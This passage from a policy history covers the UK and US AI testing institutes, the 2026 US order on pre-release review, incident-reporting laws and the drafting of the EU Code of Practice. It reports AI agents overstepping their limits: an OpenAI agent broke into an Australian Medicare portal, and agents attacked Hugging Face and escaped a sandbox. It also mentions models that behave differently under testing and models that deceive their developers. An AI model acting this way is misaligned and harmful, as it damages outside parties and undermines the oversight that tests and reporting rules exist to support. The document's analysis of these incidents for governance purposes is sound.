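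The UK's AI Safety Institute became one of the largest public testing teams, with more than 30 technical researchers by the end of its first year. It reported in early 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, dropping part of its original remit. That December it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests. Models could by then complete about half of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth at the beginning of 2024.

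These reports mostly describe the field as a whole, which is close to the monitoring that Whittlestone and Clark had in mind. They are less useful for judging whether a lab should have released a particular model.

### Who influenced the British institute

Whittlestone and Clark clearly came before the Taskforce. Blair and Hague did not, though they published their proposal for a testing laboratory, Sentinel, nearly five months before ministers announced the institute. To argue that Sentinel came first, its supporters therefore have to show that it changed the Taskforce's direction between April and September. The timing fits, but several other things happened in those months. Sunak obtained the labs' pledge before the Sentinel report came out, and Hogarth's concern about advanced AI was already public when Sunak appointed him.

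The institute matches the 2021 paper in its general purpose and some of its language. Whittlestone and Clark warned of AI deployments that "negatively surprise policymakers" and wanted early warning systems. Ministers gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" and hoped its tests would act as an early warning system. Avoiding surprise is a common reason to monitor anything, so the shared wording is weak evidence on its own that the paper influenced the institute. The institute differed from their proposal by relying on privileged access to labs' models, which they had rejected, and by testing far fewer things.

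Sentinel is a closer match in one respect, since Blair and Hague wanted it to be a public laboratory that did safety research as well as testing the strongest models. But ministers rejected much of the rest of the proposal. They didn't make the institute a regulator or give it a budget close to DeepMind's. Blair and Hague had asked for strong protection from the Treasury's processes, but Hogarth's September report confirms that the Taskforce remained subject to Treasury controls and "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". Blair and Hague also wanted to wind down AI work at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science, while ministers listed the Turing among the bodies whose work the new institute would build on.

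There is better evidence that the proposal reached someone involved in the Taskforce. Whittlestone and Clark thank Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, for feedback or discussions on drafts of their 2021 paper. In April 2023 ministers chose Clifford to advise them on developing the Taskforce until it had a chair. He was later vice-chair of its advisory board and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. He therefore knew the proposal when he helped to set up the Taskforce, although the Taskforce's first plan had little in common with it.

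ARC Evals had access while the Taskforce was choosing its tests. It had already tested GPT-4 for the ability to "autonomously replicate", and it very probably contributed to the government's interest in that ability. Hogarth's report uses ARC Evals' own phrase, "autonomous replication and adaptation", when describing the partnership.

Officials gave other explanations for the institute. Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the US in 1957. Hogarth credited Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had left his PhD in April to join the government and was the department's only frontier researcher. He said Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of the government's efforts on safety. Neither official mentioned the 2021 paper or Sentinel, but that isn't strong evidence that the two had no influence, because ministers prefer to present ideas as their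 own.

Britain would almost certainly have set up a taskforce without the think tanks, since the project already had money and a sponsor in Downing Street. But without them, the taskforce might not have become a testing institute. Hogarth hired people from Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, which a body devoted to public procurement would have had little reason to do. The safety nonprofits were among the few places outside the labs where he could find people who knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Their main contribution was probably the tests and the staff. The decision to turn the Taskforce towards safety seems to have come from Sunak, Hogarth and a few officials around them.

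### The American institute

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit and six days after Sunak's speech. She placed it in NIST. Biden's executive order, signed two days earlier, required NIST to write guidance on testing but did not create an institute.

The Commerce Department drew on the same small group of experts as Britain. In April 2024 it put Christiano in charge of AI safety at the institute. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic followed that summer. Congress had set aside up to $10 million for the institute that year, compared with the British Taskforce's initial £100 million.

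Congress had never passed a law establishing the US AI Safety Institute. Opponents could say it had no mandate, and any later commerce secretary could rename, redirect or close it. In October 2024 more than 60 companies, nonprofits and universities, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed a letter asking Congress to authorise it permanently before the end of the year. Committees in both houses had approved bills to do so, but neither became law.

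Companies that had fought SB 1047 in California had good reasons to support the institute. It tested models by agreement and could not fine companies, and a federal body with expert staff would strengthen their argument that states should not regulate frontier AI. Their support still helped the testers, who needed the labs' cooperation more than legal powers to get started.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept its voluntary agreements and its focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess rival countries' AI and resist foreign rules that would burden American companies.

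That September, CAISI published one of its most detailed evaluations, of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI found that they performed worse than American models and were easier for attackers to hijack. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so CAISI could test the models without the company's agreement, much as Whittlestone and Clark had imagined. As an American agency, CAISI could also criticise a Chinese company by name more easily than one of the American labs whose goodwill it depended on.

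Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI review their models before release, according to a news story carried by TechYes. Gold (2026), in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, reports that the Commerce Department's announcement had disappeared from its website by early June. This doesn't show that the agreements had lapsed, and in June the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described CAISI's voluntary agreements as still in place.

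### The 2026 order on testing before release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of a new model, Mythos Preview, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected partners access first so they could strengthen their defences. The announcement alarmed officials who had until then wanted as little regulation as possible, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

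The White House drafted an order that would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, but called off the signing ceremony with technology executives a few hours before it was due to start. Gold dates the cancellation to 20 May, while the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* gives 21 May. Trump said he disliked parts of the draft and did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*.

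Trump signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber defence agency 60 days to set up two things with other departments.

The first is a classified set of tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order therefore covers models based on test results, whereas earlier American rules used a compute threshold. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for a lab to train a model to score just below the cutoff, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether the NSA has left out a model it should have covered.

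The second is a voluntary framework for access. A lab can ask officials whether a model is covered and, if it is, give them the model for up to 30 days before the lab's planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order's wording ties the review to this release, although CBS News, Prairie Public and Taft all describe it as coming before a public release. If a lab plans to give a model to a few security companies on 31 March and to the public on 31 May, officials could have it from 1 March, before anyone else outside the lab. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release, officials might not get the model until 1 May, after the security companies.

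Thirty days is a maximum, so a lab could hand over the model the day before its partners got it and still meet the order's terms. The order also bars agencies from using this section to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, which rules out the release hold Alstott wanted in 2023. The order covers only cyber abilities, while CAISI's agreements also cover biological and chemical weapons. The order does not mention CAISI, and the director of NIST is only one of the officials the three lead agencies must consult.

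Accounts of the drafting suggest that industry influenced the order. According to Gold, major labs, including Anthropic, worked directly with the White House on it, and many companies wanted a shorter review because models improve so quickly. David Sacks, an investor and former Trump AI adviser, secured the 30-day limit and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it compulsory, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that Sacks understood the order to cover only models that were a large step forward in cyber ability, such as Mythos, and not routine updates. The order itself leaves the NSA to decide which models are covered.

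There is a reasonable argument for the shorter period. Sacks called it "a game changer" because labs could comply without delaying their releases, and a lab that expected a three-month delay might have refused to take part. But 30 days is not long to test a model that may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI and Microsoft welcomed the order. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought many questions remained about access, the search for software flaws and the choice of partners.

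### Who influenced the American institute

Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 paper preceded the US institute by two years and Anthropic by several months. NIST had tested facial recognition systems before anyone proposed that governments monitor AI in general, and the paper used that work as its example. Part of the idea therefore passed from a government agency to researchers and then back to the agency.

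The American institute most closely resembled the British one. The two shared a name, a focus on the strongest models and a reliance on companies' consent, and Raimondo announced hers within a week of Sunak's announcement. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the American testing process was set up to mirror safety institutes in the UK and the EU. The British comparison fits the dates, but the European one is doubtful because the EU's AI Office did not exist until 2024. If the nonprofits influenced Raimondo's decision, they may have done so mostly through the British government.

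They had more direct access once the institute existed, because Christiano was helping to run it. The labs also had access, and they supplied the models, negotiated the terms and lobbied Congress to make the institute permanent. Without any of these groups, NIST would still have written guidance on testing, because Biden's order required it. But it would probably have been slower to test unreleased models itself, because that needed the labs' consent and people who had done it before.

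Think tanks had less influence on the 2026 order. According to published accounts, its terms came from officials, labs and Sacks, and Anthropic's announcement about Mythos gave the White House an urgent reason to act. The nonprofits that pioneered testing before release may have indirectly made the order easier to accept, because the government's earlier agreements had made such testing familiar. But officials worried about Mythos would probably have asked to see the next such model early anyway.

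## Incident reporting

The testing institutes try to find dangers before a model causes harm. When they miss something, or when a lab's own test goes wrong, officials learn about it only if someone reports it. The EU, California and New York have each passed laws that require frontier developers to report serious incidents. But when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California's Office of Emergency Services decided the incident did not meet the state law's threshold.

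### Databases, exchanges and legal duties

A public database collects accounts of harm, usually from the press, for anyone to study. Contributing is voluntary, so it mostly holds incidents that are already public. A confidential exchange lets companies warn one another about problems they would rather not publish. Banking and other American industries have run such exchanges for cyber threats, called information sharing and analysis centers, since the late 1990s. A legal duty requires a company to report certain events to an authority by a deadline, and penalises it for failing to do so.

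Most proposals for AI incident reporting borrow from aviation. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system that takes reports of near misses from American pilots and air traffic controllers. NASA removes the names before sharing anything, and the aviation regulator generally does not punish unintentional mistakes that people report promptly. Near misses are worth studying because they are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes, but few pilots would report their own if they could lose their licence for it.

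### The proposals

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, launched the AI Incident Database in November 2020 with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that several large technology companies helped found. He argued that AI companies, unlike the aviation industry, had no shared record of failures and kept repeating one another's mistakes. The database archives news reports of harm from AI systems in use. Researchers at CSET later classified its entries by type of harm.

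In a 2021 paper on AI accidents, Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of CSET asked the US government to help companies share information about accidents and near misses. Their colleagues Dixon and Frase wrote in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) that there was still no concerted federal effort to collect such data. After studying reporting systems in other sectors, they proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. There is a good case for this mixture because companies can ignore a voluntary scheme, a legal duty covers only the events its drafters thought of, and members of the public notice harms that a developer never sees.

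In Britain, CLTR published Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting* in 2024. It cited more than 10,000 safety incidents that news outlets had recorded since 2014 and pointed to aviation and medicine, where authorities collect and investigate such incidents. According to UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents*, CLTR feared the technology department would miss cases such as failures of AI in public services and harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists. Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank* reports that CLTR wanted a central hub to speed up the response to major incidents and give early warning of larger harms.

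Two other 2024 papers on frontier models called for reporting before any harm occurred. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues asked developers to share safety-critical information with government, industry and civil society. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, based their proposal on cybersecurity practice, in which someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the vendor privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. They wanted a government coordinator to receive early warnings about dangerous new abilities and pass them to the agencies able to respond.

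The idea of a confidential exchange has made some progress in Washington. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers urged the government to include AI companies in the proposed center and to create a procedure for reviewing incidents. They expected voluntary sharing to become less reliable as the labs had more to lose from openness, so they asked officials to plan for a mandatory version.

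### The duties that became law

The EU AI Act requires two groups of providers to report serious incidents. Article 55 covers providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and Article 73 covers providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices, once the rules for those systems apply. Both articles use the same definition of a serious incident. The Code of Practice adds deadlines for reporting under Article 55, which sets none.

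AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California law, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) summarises New York's.

| Rule | What counts | Who receives the report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
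| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The same | The market surveillance authority of the member state where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Set by each member state |
| EU Code of Practice | The same harms, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | None of its own; Article 55 fines apply |
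| California SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with model weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same as California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

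Under California's SB 53, an incident report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The law requires every frontier developer to report, but its penalties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million, so a smaller company that trained a frontier model could ignore the requirement without risking a fine.

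### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI was running the agent on an internal test task, researching public spending on medicine, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra, still 18 June in California, it turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

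The agent got the server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program's internal files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

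OpenAI found the breach while looking back through billions of agent runs, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed a public mailbox for reporting security flaws at the agency that runs Medicare. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

The Australian government was slow too, and a reporting deadline does little good if the recipient doesn't read reports promptly. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it was sent. The government had also not noticed the intrusion on its own, and its investigation would examine that failure as well, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

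### Whether any law covered it

SB 53 would probably not have applied to the incident in Australia. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a LawAI commentary on the Hugging Face attack, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm. Nobody was hurt in Australia, and the damage was far below the $1 billion the law counts as catastrophic.

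The fourth category requires no injury or damage, but an incident must meet three conditions. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, it must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and it must do so in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the Hugging Face attack might meet the first two conditions but would have difficulty meeting the third. The Medicare case fits the category even less well, because the agent got round the Australian government's controls, and no published account describes it deceiving OpenAI.

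SB 53's exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI was testing hacking when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the exception did not apply, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding that kind of evaluation. The exception would not have covered OpenAI's Medicare task either, because that was ordinary research.

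New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so their laws would probably have missed the Medicare breach too. Article 73 of the EU AI Act would not have applied, since a research agent is not a high-risk system and Australia is not a member state. It is doubtful that Article 55 would have applied either, because reading file names and aggregate statistics would be hard to call serious harm to property or rights.

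The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, comes closest to requiring a report. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and an AI agent breaking into a government server is a cyberattack. But the breach was small, the Act's own definition does not mention cyberattacks, and it is unclear how far the duty applies to an agent used only inside the company, so OpenAI could reasonably have argued either way about whether it had to report.

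Even if all these rules had applied, none of their reporting periods would have started in June, because each depends on what the developer knows. If OpenAI learned of the breach on 12 August, the latest possible date, the deadline would have been 17 August under the Code and 27 August under California's law. New York's deadline would have been 15 August if its law had been in force and its reporting period had started immediately. The email to Australia came on 10 September, 29 days after OpenAI recorded the breach.

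New York's reporting deadline might have started to run later than California's. The New York Law Journal (2025) reported that the governor's office described it as 72 hours from "determining" that an incident occurred, while California's runs from "discovering" it. A company that spent four weeks validating the facts could claim that it had not yet determined anything. Both rules also give labs a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it searched its old records, and a lab that never searched would not have triggered either deadline.

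Even a prompt report would have gone to authorities in California, New York or the EU. SB 53 lets California pass reports to the federal government and to state bodies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments or the victims of an attack, so Australia might not have learned anything sooner. Arnold and Llerena want the US and its close allies to share selected information about AI incidents, and note that the EU AI Act already allows this under confidentiality agreements.

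By 22 August, OpenAI was asking California to widen SB 53 to cover models that bypass a third party's security controls (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). That wording would fit the Medicare breach well. OpenAI had by then known about the breach for at least ten days, and it took another 19 days to tell Australia.

### How many reports there have been

Neither California nor the EU appears to have published a count of incident reports. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary with anonymous, combined figures. New York's incident reporting duty starts the same day.

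The number of reports in California may well be zero. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the emergency office said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. If the number is zero, the summary alone won't show whether nothing serious happened, serious things happened outside the law's definition, or companies did not report. If there are a few reports, the office will have trouble describing them anonymously, because so few companies train frontier models.

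### Near misses, publicity and protection

Legislators left out much of what makes aviation reporting work, including reports of near misses. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required reports of events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting without a user's request, even if nobody was hurt. New York's legislature passed a similar definition in June 2025, then replaced it with the one California had enacted. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

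The emergency office defended the narrower law, saying SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". An office swamped with trivial reports could overlook an important one, but the reports are so short that a company could file many with little effort. Arnold and Llerena's better objection to the current definition is that the law requires a report only if an incident shows deception or a higher risk, and officials often can't tell whether it does until they have investigated. The two would instead have companies report anything unexpected that reveals advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or a failure of security, and would let an agency adjust the list by regulation.

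SB 53 also keeps the reports secret by exempting them from California's public records law. This hides unpatched software flaws from attackers and may make companies more candid, but it also denies outsiders the details. After the Hugging Face attack, researchers at rival labs and universities used what OpenAI had chosen to publish to work out many of the right questions, which a confidential filing would not have allowed.

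Pilots accept confidential reporting because it comes with protection from punishment. Jeff Alstott of RAND asked senators for a safe harbor in 2023, but SB 53 offers none, and it does not stop the attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it. California's attorney general opened an investigation after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. A lab that had kept a similar incident quiet would not have been investigated. Full immunity would go too far, because it would excuse a company that had ignored repeated warnings. The aviation scheme avoids this by protecting only unintentional mistakes.

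### Why Britain has no duty

British ministers have preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, an approach set out in a 2023 white paper. The medicines regulator, for example, already collects reports about faulty medical devices, including those that use AI. CLTR objected that some harms fall into gaps between regulators. In July 2024 the Labour government promised to legislate for the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. Such a bill would have been an obvious place for a reporting duty. Press reports in early 2025 attributed the delay partly to the government wanting to align with the Trump administration.

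This doesn't fully explain the outcome, because several of the requests in CLTR's paper needed no new law. The government could have started by recording failures of its own AI systems. In September 2025, CLTR published a report on Britain's readiness for major AI incidents, which the lawyer Whittaker describes in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*.

### Where the duties came from

The EU probably took its deadlines for reporting AI incidents from its 2017 regulation on medical devices, not from think tanks. Article 73 of the AI Act gives companies 15 days in general, 10 for a death and 2 for the most serious disruptions. The medical device regulation has the same three deadlines, with 2 days for a serious threat to public health. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, already had the 15-day duty, three months before Arnold and Toner's paper. McGregor's database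 is older than the draft, but it is a voluntary archive and doesn't require anyone to report. The EU would almost certainly have required incident reports without the think tanks, the paper or the database.

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is also weak evidence of influence. SB 1047 had the same deadline, but so do the EU's data protection law and the 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure.

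Access gave outside groups more influence in California. The nonprofits' first bill, SB 1047, contained a reporting duty, and the governor's working group also recommended one after the veto, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Without the sponsors and the working group, California would probably not have had a reporting duty by 2026. But none of them got SB 1047's broad definition.

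Think tanks may have more influence over how California applies the reporting duty. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, advises the state on carrying out SB 53, including how to sort incident reports. Its contributors include staff of GovAI and the evaluation nonprofit Transluce, and one contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

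## Writing the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Incident reporting is one of ten commitments in the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. The other nine cover much of what ARC Evals and the labs had been developing since 2023, including risk thresholds, safeguards and outside testing. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. A few of them had already proposed similar rules as researchers, so these ideas moved unusually directly from papers to an official text.

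### Why the Act needed a code

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk, mostly those above the 10²⁵ threshold, to test the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Releasing a model openly does not remove these duties, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

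Article 55 doesn't specify how many tests are enough, who should run them or what result should stop a release. EU product safety law usually leaves such details to technical standards from European standards bodies, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. Standards take years to write, so Article 56 of the Act provided for a code of practice that could be ready sooner.

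A provider that signs the Code gets less paperwork and more legal certainty. One that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and prove it in some other way, which the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* warns may take more time and effort. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) predicted that regulators would look harder at such companies. However, the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

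### Thirteen authors and a thousand participants

In July 2024 the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, invited people to take part in drafting the code. Nearly 1,000 attended the first meeting, online on 30 September. They split into four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance. Each group's chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text, and everyone else could comment in meetings or in writing within two weeks.

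The AI Office picked the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs from experts who had applied. Three members of the European Parliament had questioned the timing of the appointments and the group's international expertise, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*. Four of the chairs and vice-chairs, all academics, handled transparency and copyright, and the other nine wrote the Safety and Security chapter. The table draws on their official biographies, reproduced in Sharing4Good's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

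| Author | Working group | Background in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias Samwald (chair) | Risk assessment | Medical University of Vienna |
| Marta Ziosi | Risk assessment | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, working on standards for frontier AI |
| Alexander Zacherl | Risk assessment | Helped build the UK AI Safety Institute's research team; earlier at DeepMind |
| Yoshua Bengio (chair) | Technical safeguards | University of Montreal and the Mila institute |
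| Daniel Privitera | Technical safeguards | Founder of the KIRA Center, an AI policy nonprofit in Berlin |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Technical safeguards | Cambridge doctoral student; co-founded the UK institute as a ministerial adviser |
| Marietje Schaake (chair) | Internal governance | Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament |
| Markus Anderljung | Internal governance | Former deputy director of GovAI |
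| Anka Reuel | Internal governance | Stanford doctoral student in technical AI governance |

None of the thirteen biographies lists a current job at a lab, but the AI Office invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. It justified this by calling the providers the Code's "main addressees", and it promised to give all participants the minutes. The first workshop was on 23 October 2024, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists a fourth for late March 2025.

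Corporate Europe Observatory, which had accused technology companies of having privileged access during the negotiations on the Act, made the same complaint about the Code in spring 2025. The complaint had merit, because a company could explain its difficulties to the drafters in a small meeting, while a civil society group competed with hundreds of others for attention. Outsiders could learn what the companies had argued only later, from minutes. But the drafters also needed to know which tests a lab could run, and the labs were the best source for that. The changes between drafts are better evidence of what the meetings achieved, and some favored the companies while others went against them.

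Drafts of the code came out on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The final text was due in May but came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

### The safety framework

The first draft required providers of the most powerful models to write a "Safety and Security Framework", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. Every later version kept this requirement, but the drafters cut much of the text around it. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had sixteen commitments on systemic risk and dropped the performance indicators used to measure compliance. The final chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), has ten commitments.

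Under the final text, a provider divides each major risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one the model has not reached. In its framework, the provider describes the safeguards each tier would need and estimates when it will reach the next one. Before release, the provider assesses the model, adds a safety margin for errors and later improvements, and may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable.

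Suppose a lab sets three tiers for hacking, and a new model scores just short of the third. Testing may not have brought out everything the model can do, so the lab applies a safety margin and treats it as a third-tier model. If the third-tier safeguards aren't finished, the lab has to hold the model back, add them and repeat the whole assessment.

This duty is stricter than California's because a signatory must describe its safeguards and justify why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also send the AI Office its unredacted framework. But each lab still sets its own tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable.

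Civil society groups thought the drafters had given up too much. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wrote that the third draft's safeguards had been "considerably diluted from the first draft", with fewer risks in scope and weaker protection for whistleblowers. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the working groups, warned that the draft's requirements were moving "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act" on transparency and fundamental rights.

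The final text answers these complaints only in part. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination and privacy are only examples to consider when looking for further risks. The text lists not retaliating against whistleblowers as one sign of a "healthy risk culture", alongside anonymous staff surveys. Providers must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* still considers the summaries a significant improvement, since several companies had published no framework.

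### Evaluation by outsiders

Outside evaluation was harder to keep in the Code. The Act's recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing", which a company can reasonably read as a choice, but the Code's drafters wanted both. After the third draft, some industry bodies said that "serious issues remain" and called the external risk assessments burdensome, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, by contrast, welcomed changes in the same draft that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves, and called independent assessment "a critical mechanism to ensure meaningful scrutiny".

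*European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Code kept the requirement for independent testing despite talk of dropping it. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model. The evaluators need enough computing power, information and access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. These terms address many of the problems with ARC's test of GPT-4.

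One of the Code's two exceptions lets a company go without outside evaluators if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. The company must then count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. There are so few evaluators that a company could plausibly need this exception, though a leading lab would find it hard to claim that nobody is qualified, given METR and Apollo Research.

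The other exception is for models that are no more dangerous than one already in use, and companies disputed its terms. According to *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, a modified model qualified under the third draft if it came directly from a model that had passed the Code's full assessment and scored no higher than that model on any relevant benchmark. The paper argued that scoring no higher in a majority of benchmark categories should be enough.

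The drafters refused, and under the final text the new model's scores must all be equal to or lower than the reference model's, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk. But they loosened two other conditions. The new model no longer has to derive from the reference model, and any model that was on the market before the Code came out can be the reference, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

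For example, a lab that released a model in June 2025 could train an unrelated model a year later. If the new model scores no higher on hacking and the lab foresees no new way for it to cause harm, the lab can skip outside evaluation of its hacking ability, even if no outsider ever tested the 2025 model. This gap is limited because a lab's strongest new model will normally score higher than its older ones, so the exception mostly applies to smaller and cheaper models.

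The Code also protects evaluators who test a model after release. The company must give enough of these evaluators free access. It can't retaliate over their findings if they follow its rules, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Evaluators who test before release have no comparable right to publish. METR's restrictive agreement with OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore have been compatible with the Code.

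### Where the wording matches

Most of the framework's parts appear in earlier documents.

| Subject | Earlier text | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Planning ahead | Anthropic, 2023: define each safety level before training a model that reaches the one below | At least one risk tier that the model has not reached |
| Stopping | Seoul commitments, 2024: "not to develop or deploy a model" if the company can't keep a risk below its threshold | Proceed with development, release or use only if the risks are acceptable |
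| Margin for error | Anthropic, 2023: a sixfold gap in effective compute between the alarm and the danger | A safety margin "appropriate for the systemic risk", with no number |
| When to test | Anthropic, 2023: after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | "Trigger points" chosen by the provider, such as time or training compute |
| Attackers to defend against | RAND, 2024: about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million | The same, with the budget in euros |

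The last row is the closest match between a think tank's text and an official one in this history. RAND's report on securing model weights sorts attackers into five classes, and the Code's definition of "non-state external threats" repeats the third almost word for word, including the detail that the attackers have major existing infrastructure but no existing access to their target. The wording is too similar to have been written independently, and the Code cites the RAND report elsewhere as an example of relevant guidance.

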